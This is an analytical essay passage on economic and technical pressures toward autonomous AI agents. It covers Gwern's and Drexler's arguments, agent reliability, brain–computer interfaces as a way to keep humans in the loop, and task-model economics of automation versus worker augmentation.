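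The best-known case for the technical half is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It reached a professional level by learning to predict human moves, then surpassed people by playing against itself and learning from the results. A simpler case is finding the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". A system that learns from random examples needs on the order of 1/ε examples to get within an error of ε. A system that chooses each example can halve the remaining interval every time, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of 1%, that is roughly 7 examples instead of 100.

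### Which premises the objections attack

The claim that a person sets the pace (premise 2) assumes that somebody approves every step. People can get much of what they want from an agent while approving less and keeping some control. A trading program, for example, can place its own orders within limits that people have set. Grace's daily check-in is another example. These designs weaken the case for removing people altogether, but people who adopt them accept that approving each step takes too much time, which is the part of the argument that separates agents from assistants.

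The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled showed that whether the person causes more errors than they correct (premise 4) depends on the task. Gwern's premise is about what happens as the AI improves. On that question it fits the evidence from chess well, but it fits less well where people know something the AI has no access to.

Gwern lists reasons why competition might not remove the person (premise 5): regulation, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters, and the risk that many systems fail together. In August 2012, a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $400 million in under an hour. A firm that has seen this may decide that a slower process is cheaper. Gwern replies that such obstacles may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". That seems right for regulation, since a ban can reduce the number of agents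 without making anyone want them less. But fear of a disaster reduces the pressure itself, because a firm that expects an agent to lose money has less reason to want one.

The claim that an agent can do anything a tool can (premise 6) is close to true by definition, but it applies to the best possible systems. Gwern concedes that an agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and that training it may take much more computing power. Customers choose among existing products, and the best tool on sale can be better than the best agent on sale.

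The weakest point is the technical claim about choosing data and computations (premise 7), because it stretches the meaning of "agent". Gwern counts as agents a neural network that decides which parts of an image to examine closely and a training program that picks the next examples to learn from. A company can put either inside a product that only answers questions. AlphaGo learned by acting within a game, but a player could use the finished program purely for advice. The premise therefore gives developers a reason to use methods from agent research, but much less reason to let the finished product act in the world.

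### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether anyone would need a single general agent. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) observes that research and development produces AI systems, which provide services by performing tasks. Research and development itself consists of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it. The result is a process that can produce a new service for any task people need. Drexler argues that this process already amounts to general intelligence, even if no single system is generally intelligent.

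The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrated the idea in *Book Review* (2019), about Drexler's longer report on the subject. Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate systems, and there was no reason to write one AI that both translated languages and played Go. Even AI research could be divided among several services that each solve certain problems, with human researchers combining the results. Alexander wrote that automating every part of that research might be possible but would not be anybody's first choice.

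Drexler's model answers Bostrom's claim that the variety of tasks makes a general system necessary. It is a weaker answer to Gwern's economic premises, because a bounded service can also work without people. For example, no one approves each sentence when a service translates a thousand documents overnight. Someone or something also has to choose the services, pass results from one to the next and decide when the work is done. A person doing this becomes the slow step as the services improve, but software that does it is already close to being an agent.

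*Comprehensive AI services* quotes Drexler as calling agents "a class of service-providing products" and denying that they are a necessary engine of progress. According to Alexander's *Book Review*, he assumed that someone would eventually build a self-improving general agent, and hoped that people would by then have services strong enough to defend themselves. His model therefore predicts less pressure to build general agents, but considerable pressure to automate particular tasks.

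### What happened to language models

Language models, the systems behind today's chat assistants, became an unplanned test of these writers' arguments. They learned mainly by predicting text that people had written. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because it answered questions and drafted text, and users decided what to do with the output.

Within months people were turning such models into agents. In March 2023 OpenAI began to let ChatGPT call other companies' software, and an independent programmer released Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's models in a loop. The user gives such a program a goal, and the program repeatedly prompts the model for the next action, carries it out, and adds the result to the model's input. Auto-GPT often got stuck or repeated itself, but turning the models into an agent had taken little new code. The coding agent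 that GitHub added after its suggestion tool, and the 30 systems in the index by Staufer and colleagues, were built the same way with better models.

Tools did become agents, as predicted, and adding the execution was easy, as Karnofsky's two steps implied. The record on the other claims is more mixed. Language models gained most of their breadth from fixed collections of text, which goes against the technical half of Gwern's argument. But from 2024 developers relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that work, and this brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Gwern added a note that the danger of agent-like plans inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents. One general model now does the work of many of the separate services Drexler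 described, although companies often sell it as products for narrower tasks.

Tools came before agents, but this does not show that tools raised the demand for agents. Long before anyone had a useful AI assistant, Licklider expected that machines would eventually work alone. OpenAI was already aiming at "highly autonomous systems" in its 2018 Charter, when it had no assistant to sell. Programmers also built agents quickly in 2023, which suggests that many of them had wanted one for some time and were only waiting for a model good enough to try. On this reading, developers had to build tools first because models could write a sensible paragraph before they could complete a long task.

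The same speed also fits the opposite reading. People who copied commands out of a chat window and pasted the error messages back in soon learned how much of the work was copying, and may have wanted an agent for that reason. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that companies make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. That is probably true, but users might have wanted agents just as much without the tools.

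The case that tools made agents easier to build is stronger. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that tool-like models speed up the development of later agents, because an agent can use planning ability that developers created for other purposes. Auto-GPT and its successors, for example, ran on models that companies had already trained and were selling. If money follows products that look achievable, making agents easier to build adds to the pressure to build them, even if using an assistant did not change what customers wanted.

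### Unreliable agents

Gwern expected people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this exception applies widely. They argued that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense, so companies have a commercial reason to keep people in control, and that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI. On this view, an unreliable system is worth more as a collaborator than as a replacement, which counts against the claim that competition rewards companies for removing people.

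Small error rates do add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its own mistakes, will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. But the objection can weaken quickly as accuracy improves, since at 99.9% per step the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

How reliable an agent must be before human checks stop being worthwhile depends on how much a failure costs. Let *q* be the share of tasks the agent gets right, *L* the loss from an uncaught failure, and *c* the cost of a human check. A check that catches every failure is worth paying for when (1 − *q*) × *L* is greater than *c*. If a check costs $20 and a failure loses $1,000, the check is worth paying for until the agent is right 98% of the time. If a failure loses $100,000, that threshold rises to 99.98%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument should therefore hold longest where failures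 are expensive and hard to notice. It is weaker in programming, where automatic tests find many errors before a person has to look.

Agents in 2026 are far more capable than Auto-GPT was, and their results show a limit to the argument. Microsoft's MAI-DxO got about one in six of its difficult cases wrong, which is unreliable by most standards, but the physicians in the same comparison did far worse. An employer compares an agent with the people available, so an agent that makes many mistakes may still be the better choice. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a physician working with the system to be most valuable, but the comparison did not test this.

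In programming, companies have kept people in the process, but not at every step. With GitHub's coding agent, for example, a person reviews only the finished changes. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that buyers would still want someone to check the work, but this has not stopped people from delegating whole tasks. Because the check now comes at the end, one person can review the output of several agents, as long as they can read it all.

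## 2016 onward: brain–computer interfaces as an answer to AI

If people are the slow step in a process, an employer can remove them from it, or somebody can try to make them faster. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 partly to try to make people faster. The company makes a brain–computer interface that surgeons implant in the skull. Its first users are people with paralysis, but Musk also wanted it to help healthy people keep up with AI.

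### The case for merging

Musk believes that people think much faster than they can communicate. "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow," he said of the problem Neuralink was meant to solve. According to *Wiring the Brain for AI*, he added in 2019 that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that with a fast interface "we will have the option to go along for the ride". The unofficial fan site Muskwiki also describes a safety motive, which is that AI would be easier to keep aligned with what humanity collectively wants if people could express themselves faster.

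Sam Altman, who had co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others in 2015, made a related argument in *The Merge* (2017). He wrote that superhuman AI is going to happen unless humans destroy themselves first, and that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. People could end up as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". It might involve electrodes in the brain, or everyone might just become very close friends with a chatbot.

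Altman assumed that somebody would build superhuman AI, and Musk also assumed that AI would outpace people, so neither offered brain–computer interfaces as an alternative to building it. If AI stopped improving, their reason for healthy people to get implants would mostly disappear, though the medical reasons would remain.

The argument has two further premises, which its supporters seldom spell out. One is that communication speed is what limits people. Suppose a manager spends nine minutes reading and judging an AI system's report and one minute typing a reply. An interface that made the reply instant would shorten the job from ten minutes to nine. It would help much more if the manager already knew what to say and spent most of the time typing.

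The other premise is that a connected person would stay in control. A faster connection lets someone send more instructions, but it doesn't improve the instructions or ensure that the machine follows them, so a connected person may still have no control. Altman's own example also casts doubt on the premise. He thought the merge had already begun with phones and social media, and he complained that "our phones control us" and that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms wanted him to do.

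### From electrodes to words

The best-documented implant belongs to a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how it turns his attempts to speak into text:

1. Four small arrays, with 64 electrodes each, record electrical activity in the part of the brain that controls the muscles of speech.
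2. A computer condenses the recordings into a stream of numbers that describe this activity.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which English speech sounds he is trying to make.
4. A language model finds the most likely sequence of words, from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic copy of his old voice can read them out.

Other decoders turn imagined hand movements into cursor movements and clicks. The system relies on him trying to speak or imagining movement, so it is far from reading arbitrary thoughts.

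Neuralink uses a robot to insert flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain, and the threads connect to an implant in the skull, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to avoid putting anything into brain tissue and instead use methods that reach deep into the brain, such as ultrasound (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

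### What the devices can do

The man in the study by Card and colleagues used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, with no researchers present. He communicated about 183,000 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute and kept a full-time job. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, he communicated at about 31 words per minute when he tried to speak aloud, and the system got more than 99% of words right. When he mouthed the words instead, he reached about 50 words per minute, but accuracy was 96.5%. In everyday use he rated 53% of sentences as entirely correct, corrected another 13% himself and called 26% mostly correct.

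Neuralink announced a higher speed in October 2026. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that one participant with ALS reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong. The trial, which is to include about six people, mainly tests safety. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) points out that Neuralink has not said whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was repeating set sentences. It also notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had reached 78 words per minute in 2023. The speed record has therefore barely moved in three years, while accuracy and everyday use have improved a great deal.

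A third approach decodes attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Users score higher when they select targets faster or have more targets to choose from. The record for a brain–computer interface in 2017 was 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* (2024). By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants, one of whom passed 10 within a week, while able-bodied people reach 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). These are the company's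 figures, and the mouse score depends on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), the mouse score was about 5 to 6, and the interface, which needs no surgery, scored less than 0.5.

Silverman reports that by November 2026 Neuralink had put implants in more than 30 people, and the US regulator had allowed the company's first pivotal trial, for people with ALS. The results of a pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device. Other companies are also pursuing medical uses, including Science Corporation, which is developing an implant to restore sight.

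### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a better implant would not let a healthy person communicate much faster than by talking or typing, because the brain itself is the slow part. They estimate that people perceive, decide and act at only about 10 bits per second.

Their first example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or two words per second. If a word has five characters, that is ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist works at

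2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Slow fingers might explain this, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so studying it means taking in about 65 bits. In one record solve, the studying took about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The solving took only slightly longer, but it should have taken far longer if hands were much slower than minds.

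The same formula can compare speech implants with ordinary communication. The figures in the last column do not account for errors and are not comparable with cursor scores, which come from a different kind of task.

| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary keyboard, top speed (Brown University) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Speech implant at home (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 4.7 |
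| Neuralink speech implant, first week (凤凰网) | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typing (Zheng and Meister) | 120 | 10 |
| Recommended pace for narration (Zheng and Meister) | 160 | 13 |

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he use a telephone instead of an implant. On this estimate, implants can still improve, but they have little left to gain once they match speech.

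Ten bits per second is only a rough figure. The results in their own table range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 30–50 for recognizing objects, and one study of 17 languages put speech at 39. Even Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an essay published by the implant maker Paradromics, accepts a ceiling of about 50. That ceiling would allow a large gain over typing but a small one over speech measured the same way. Musk has forecast that implants will beat existing records by orders of magnitude.

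The estimate also leaves out unconscious signals, such as those we use to keep our balance. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that including them would give a far higher rate, though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Since people normally instruct AI systems consciously, this objection does little to support the merging argument. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) raises the more relevant objection that the measurements come from people acting through their bodies. They could therefore have missed a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. The speedcubing result is evidence against such a stream, but it concerns one well-practised skill.

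Implants may still need to record more than a few bits per second. Paradromics argues this in *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. The company has an interest in the claim because it sells high-capacity implants, but Jiang agrees. The signals for one intended word are scattered among noisy activity in many neurons, so more electrodes can make decoding more reliable even if the person speaks no faster.

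### Restoring, speeding up and improving thought

Trials have shown that implants can restore lost abilities. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth, Vance reports in the magazine profile *The Merge*. He can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

There is much less evidence that implants can make output faster than a healthy person's. No speech implant in these trials came close to ordinary talking speed. Neuralink's best cursor score is slightly above the range the company gives for mouse users, but clicking on targets quickly is a small part of most work.

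None of these trials tested whether an interface could improve thought. Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because a pianist's brain activity is specific to that pianist's hands and muscles and shaped by years of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. He leaves open whether an interface could one day write facts or concepts into the brain.

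The argument for merging with AI depends on at least the second of these abilities and probably the third. A healthy person who got today's best speech implant would communicate more slowly than before.

### Where the money and people go

If interfaces were substitutes for autonomous AI, we would expect some investors and engineers to be moving from AI to interfaces. Funding for interfaces is certainly growing. Science Corporation raised $400 million in November 2026 (Dina, *Max Hodak's brain-computer interface for 'form vision' raises $400m*, 2026), and Precision Neuroscience raised $250 million in September (Dina, *'The brain can recover': Ackman backs Precision Neuroscience*, 2026).

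These sums are tiny compared with AI spending. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in financing for 31 selected companies over their whole history, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of that is for AI, but at that rate Amazon would spend the interface companies' total in about a week. Even if all the interface funding had come out of AI budgets, the loss to AI developers would have been very small.

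The most direct link between the AI and brain–computer interface industries is OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs in January 2026. TechInformed reports that the round raised about $250 million and valued the new company at roughly $850 million. OpenAI did not disclose its share, but a source told TechCrunch that it invested the most, according to *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman's brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*. Although the deal puts AI money into interfaces, OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents them as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI, so the company evidently expects them to make its main product more useful. Altman's role in both companies also makes the deal a poor guide to what an independent AI company would do.

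The founders have not moved from one field to the other either. Musk started a second AI developer, xAI, in 2023, seven years after Neuralink. Altman runs OpenAI while co-founding Merge Labs "in a personal capacity". In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted "to build tools to augment and elevate people", as The Nation (2026) reports, but the company continued to develop agents. At least one employee has moved from interfaces to AI. Paul Merolla, a member of Neuralink's founding team, left in 2022 and later founded an AI company, according to Contrary Research. Max Hodak left to start Science Corporation, which also works on interfaces. A few careers can't show a trend, and both founders would probably have built AI without any interest in implants.

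### Do interfaces increase demand for AI?

AI has made interfaces better. Card and colleagues improved their speech decoder by switching to a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. OpenAI expects future interfaces to use AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. These examples show that better AI raises the demand for interfaces. The pressure to build autonomous AI depends instead on whether better interfaces raise the demand for AI, and the evidence for that is thinner.

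Brain recordings might become training data for AI. OpenAI and Merge Labs plan to work together on scientific foundation models, which are large models trained on research data, though OpenAI does not say that these will make its agents more capable. Very little such brain data exists so far. The man in the study by Card and colleagues produced just under two million words in 19 months, while language models are trained on trillions.

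Brain–computer interfaces could more plausibly affect demand for AI agents through their users' needs. With his cursor, the same man reached 2.9 bits per second, well below the usual scores for a mouse, but he could produce sentences fairly quickly. An agent that carries out fifty clicks after one spoken instruction saves someone in his position more effort than it saves a person with working hands. Zheng and Meister recommend a similar arrangement for people with paralysis who can speak, in which the person gives a few words of command and a robot predicts the rest. But a person who can operate a computer again may prefer to do things without help, and may need an agent less than before. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, and there are too few users for either to affect the AI market yet.

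The idea of merging with AI may affect the pressure to build it more than the devices do. People who expect to share in the abilities of superhuman AI have less reason to oppose its development. If legislators or voters came to expect this, the promise of an interface could increase the pressure to build such AI long before a useful interface existed. This is a guess, and Altman's essay also called for the world to coordinate and take the problem more seriously.

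### Supervising faster machines

Interfaces could still become important. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world without new technology, including a faster merger with machines. If interfaces let people supervise faster AI systems, companies and armies would gain less by removing people from the process.

The ten-bit limit still lets a person choose among 1,024 (2¹⁰) options every second, which is plenty for approving a plan or stopping a machine. A supervisor has more difficulty knowing which option to choose, because that requires reading and understanding what the machine is doing. Zheng and Meister's table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second. Faster output wouldn't help a supervisor understand the machine. An interface would have to improve understanding itself, and that is the ability with the least evidence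 that an interface can improve it.

Some supervision might not need deliberate communication. Jiang notes that a high-capacity implant could pick up error signals, fatigue and lapses of attention. An implant that detected a supervisor's alarm could in principle pause a machine before the supervisor spoke. But people are often alarmed by harmless things. Jiang also argues that a decoded brain state counts as a person's own expression only once they have confirmed it. Waiting for confirmation would lose much of the time saved, though a pause is usually easy to undo.

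Better supervision would also make agents safer to use, so companies might want more of them even as they had less reason to run them unsupervised. Either effect would take years. GitHub went from an assistant to an agent in four years, while Neuralink took ten years from its founding to get permission for a pivotal trial in people with a severe disease. Healthy people would need a much stronger reason to accept brain surgery, and until they accept it, anyone supervising AI will have to rely on screens, speech and keyboards.

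## 2018 onward: the economics of assisting workers and of replacing their tasks

An employer who wants more output from each hour of work can give workers better software or buy software that does the work without them. Economists study this choice with the task model, which treats a job as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version behind much of the current debate about AI. They built it to explain wages and employment, but it also shows what an employer gains by automating, which is the commercial part of the pressure to build autonomous AI.

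### Three effects of automation

Suppose a translation agency buys software that writes first drafts. It needs fewer people for drafting, which is the displacement effect. Its prices fall, so customers order more translations, and the agency needs more people for tasks the software can't do, such as editing. This is the productivity effect. Some translators may also take on new kinds of work, such as checking how the software handles legal terms. Economists call this the reinstatement effect, because new tasks bring people back into production. In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) consider new tasks the stronger of the forces that offset displacement.

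New tasks have not always made up for the work lost to automation. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used industry data to show that US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because automation displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks reinstated fewer of them and productivity grew more slowly. Their data end before language models arrived.

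The model also describes how a firm decides whether to automate a task. If a worker earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *a* units in that hour, each unit costs *w*/*a*. In the version in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), the firm uses a machine when its cost per unit, *c*, is no higher than *w*/*a*. If the machine is only slightly cheaper, automating the task saves the firm almost nothing, but the worker still loses the task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

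An assistant raises *a*, so if *w* and *c* stay the same, some borderline tasks stay with people. This doesn't happen if wages rise as fast as output, or if the machine improves as fast as the assistant.

### Excess incentives to automate

Brynjolfsson argues that employers automate more than is good for society. Labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget, so cutting it is an obvious way to save. Many investors also prefer "scalable" companies, which often means ones that can grow without hiring. Helping workers use AI well is expensive by comparison. A company may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible human capital for every dollar it spends on machine learning, and a competitor can then hire away the people it trained.

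He illustrates the possible loss with a thought experiment. If engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, people would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but still bloodletting instead of modern medicine. Most of the value economies have created since then came from new goods and services. A company that only automates its existing tasks may therefore miss the larger gain.

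The trap in his title is political, because workers whom nobody needs lose their bargaining power and then can't insist on a share of the wealth or on a different use of the technology. Augmented workers keep that power, which has opposite effects on the pressure to automate. They can resist being replaced, but they can also win higher pay, which increases what an employer would save by replacing them.

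Brynjolfsson also saw a practical limit to automation. In 2018, he and two colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. The research predates today's agents, so it is weak evidence about what they can do.

### When AI takes over a scarce skill

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that automating one person's skill can augment everyone who lacked it. In their model, each unit of output requires two one-hour tasks. Only specialists do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. Everyone works two hours, so a specialist produces one unit.

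An AI system then takes over the first task at a cost of *c* per unit, measured in output. Every worker can now spend both hours on the second task and produce two units, minus a share β that the firm loses because nobody does the whole job any more. After paying for the AI, each worker produces

2 × (1 − β) × (1 − *c*).

If β is 0.2 and *c* is 0.4, this comes to 0.96. Suppose that specialists used to earn up to 1, that everyone else earned 0.7 in other work, and that there were two other workers for every specialist. Each group of three then earned at most 2.4 in total. With the AI, they can earn up to 2.88 if competition for workers passes the gains on to them. The specialist may lose a little, and the other two gain. But if everyone had been a specialist, adopting the AI would lower income per worker from as much as 1 to 0.96. The same technology can therefore lead to either Brynjolfsson's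 trap or the happier outcome, depending on how many people lacked the skill.

In another case in the model, no firm adopts the AI, but specialists still earn less because employers could adopt it. Employers then benefit from an autonomous system without buying it, so its sales would understate its influence. The lower pay also reduces what employers would save by adopting the AI.

The clearest example is London's taxi drivers, most of whom studied for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Phone maps then gave anyone the same ability and, together with apps that match drivers and passengers, opened the work to millions of people around the world. Agrawal and colleagues expect something similar in medicine, where AI diagnosis might hurt many of the 760,000 US physicians and surgeons but let 3 million registered nurses do more.

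They claim only that their argument is plausible, and leave open whether the owners of AI will keep most of the gains. As an example of the opposite pattern, they cite personal computers, which came partly from Engelbart's tradition of augmentation but helped educated workers most and displaced many clerical workers. A technology's purpose is therefore a poor guide to who benefits from it. It may also be a poor guide to the pressure to automate, which depends partly on which tasks remain. Once an app handles navigation, the driver's main remaining task is driving, which engineers were already trying to automate.

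### Taxes on people and on software

Taxes add to the incentive to automate. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make a profit of $1 billion, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both pay tax on their profits, but only the first generates payroll taxes and taxes on its employees' incomes.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the gap between taxes on labour and taxes on software and equipment in the United States. They put the effective tax on labour at 25.5%, or 33.5% including the public benefits people lose when they take a job. The effective tax on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

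About half of the decline up to the 2010s came from depreciation allowances, which let a firm deduct the cost of an investment from its taxable profit, normally over several years. From 2002 Congress let firms deduct more of the cost immediately, and from 2018 the full cost of most equipment and software. Firms prefer this because a tax saving today is worth more than the same saving later.

In the model, the best tax rates would have been 18.2% on labour and 26.7% on capital. Replacing the 2010s rates with these would have reduced the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raised employment by 4.0%. These results depend on how strongly savings respond to taxes, which economists dispute. In comments published with the paper, Eric Zwick noted that an earlier study had found the supply of capital to be about ten times as responsive as in the model. He added that early deductions change only when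 a firm pays tax, so they are worth little when interest rates are low. Studies of these deductions had found that employment stayed the same or rose.

Lawrence Katz pointed out that a government that wanted to tax only investment that displaces workers would have to identify that investment, which is difficult because some software displaces people while other software helps them. This is even harder with AI, since an assistant and an agent may now be two settings of the same product.

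The 5% rate reflects 2018 law. The immediate deduction shrank to 80% of the cost for purchases in 2023 and 60% in 2024, before a July 2025 law permanently restored the full deduction. The same law again let companies deduct the cost of domestic software development immediately, after three years of having to spread it over five years. Tax policy has therefore moved back towards favouring software, and interest rates have been higher than in the 2010s, which makes early deductions more valuable.

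These rules mainly help the owners of data centres, who may pass some of the saving on to customers. A company that rents AI by the month gets no special benefit, because it can already deduct the fee immediately, as it does wages. For that company, the larger difference is that wages carry payroll tax and AI subscriptions do not. Cheaper software lowers the price of both assistants and agents, but an employer who chooses an assistant still pays payroll tax on the worker who uses it.

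### When assistance raises the reward for automation

The reward for automating a piece of work depends on how much of it there is and how much each unit would save. If a firm makes *Q* units, people produce them at *w*/*a* each and an agent could produce them at *c* each, the firm would gain

*Q* × (*w*/*a* − *c*).

An assistant raises *a*, which reduces the savings on each unit. But cheaper work can attract more customers and raise *Q*, and the AI progress behind the assistant may lower *c*.

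In an invented example, workers earn $60 an hour and each produces one unit an hour. The firm sells 100 units, and an agent would cost $30 a unit, so automating the work would save the firm 100 × ($60 − $30) = $3,000. An assistant then raises each worker's output to 1.5 units an hour, which lowers the cost of a unit to $40, and the price falls in proportion. If the demand elasticity is 2, meaning a 1% lower price raises sales by about 2%, sales grow to 100 × (60/40)² = 225 units.

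If the agent still costs $30 a unit, the gain from automating falls to 225 × ($40 − $30) = $2,250, so the assistant has lowered the pressure to automate. If the same AI progress also cuts the agent's cost to $10, the gain rises to 225 × ($40 − $10) = $6,750. More than half of this rise comes from the cheaper agent. Without the assistant, a $10 agent would have gained the firm $5,000, so the assistant added $1,750.

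| Agent's cost per unit | Gain without the assistant | Gain with the assistant, elasticity 2 | Gain with the assistant, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $3,000 | $2,250 | $1,225 |
| $10 | $5,000 | $6,750 | $3,674 |

In the last column, people buy only a little more of the product when it gets cheaper, and the assistant lowers the gain at either agent cost. In general, a small improvement in the assistant raises the gain only if the agent would save more than 1/ε of the cost of human work, where ε is the demand elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, the agent has to cost less than half as much as a person. With an elasticity of 1 or less, the assistant can't raise the gain, because no agent can save more than the whole cost of human work.

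The example assumes that wages stay fixed, that the price equals the cost of labour (so the assistant itself is free), and that the firm makes the same quantity before and after it adopts the agent.

The fixed quantity matters most when the gain rises. A company with a $10 agent could attract the extra customers without an assistant by cutting its own price. Its best price would be $20, and it would sell 900 units and make $9,000, whether or not people with assistants offered the same thing for $40. With a $30 agent, it would have to match their price of $40, and its profit would fall from $3,000 to $2,250. If companies are free to set prices and demand is otherwise unchanged, making human work cheaper never makes an agent more profitable.

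An employer might still see the $6,750 saving in the short run, when its wage bill has grown from $6,000 to $9,000 and an agent could do the same work for $2,250. An assistant could also raise demand permanently if customers discovered uses for the product that they would not have found because of a lower price alone.

An assistant can make agents more attractive more directly, by speeding up the checking of their work. Suppose $10 of the agent's $30 cost is for computing and $20 is for the 20 minutes a person spends checking each unit. If the assistant halves the checking time, the agent's cost falls to $20. The gain is then 225 × ($40 − $20) = $4,500, compared with $3,000 before the assistant, and it would rise even if the quantity were not held fixed. Such an assistant can thus complement an agent while also competing with it to produce the work.

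If wages rise in step with output, from $60 to $90 an hour, each unit costs $60 again and sales return to 100. The gain from automating is then $3,000 or $5,000, depending on the agent, the same as without the assistant. Something like this has happened over long periods. Brynjolfsson notes that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, as people worked with better and better tools. An assistant that helps a single occupation probably affects pay less than one that helps everybody, because employers can recruit from other occupations.

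Pay can also rise because certain workers become hard to do without. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite evidence that firms direct automation at "high-rent" tasks, where people earn more than they could elsewhere. Firms may do so even if it lowers total productivity, as long as the owners' share grows enough. So an assistant that makes a group of experts indispensable could also give firms more reason to automate their work.

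The reverse happened with taxis. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the earnings of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the average in 2000 to 55% in 2018, probably because of ride-hailing apps. The number of drivers grew by around 60% according to their text, although the counts in their notes imply 170%. Lower pay reduces the saving from replacing each driver, but having more drivers raises the total saving. Driverless taxis are now spreading in US cities, but the apps weren't the original reason for building them. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, before Uber had carried any passengers.

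### Tools that make expertise more valuable

Acemoglu and colleagues want developers to build "pro-worker" AI, which they define as AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five categories and illustrate most of them with examples from an electrician's work.

| Category | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
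| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Uncertain |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain |
| Automating | A robot that installs cables | Lowers it |
| Creating new tasks | Fibre optics, which need new skills to install | Raises it |
| Levelling expertise | A blood oximeter, which lets a technician take a reading that used to require a laboratory | Helps newcomers, may hurt experts |

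Only technologies that create new tasks count as clearly pro-worker. Much of what people call augmentation has an uncertain effect on workers. An electrician who works faster may earn more, or may earn less if the price of the work falls far enough.

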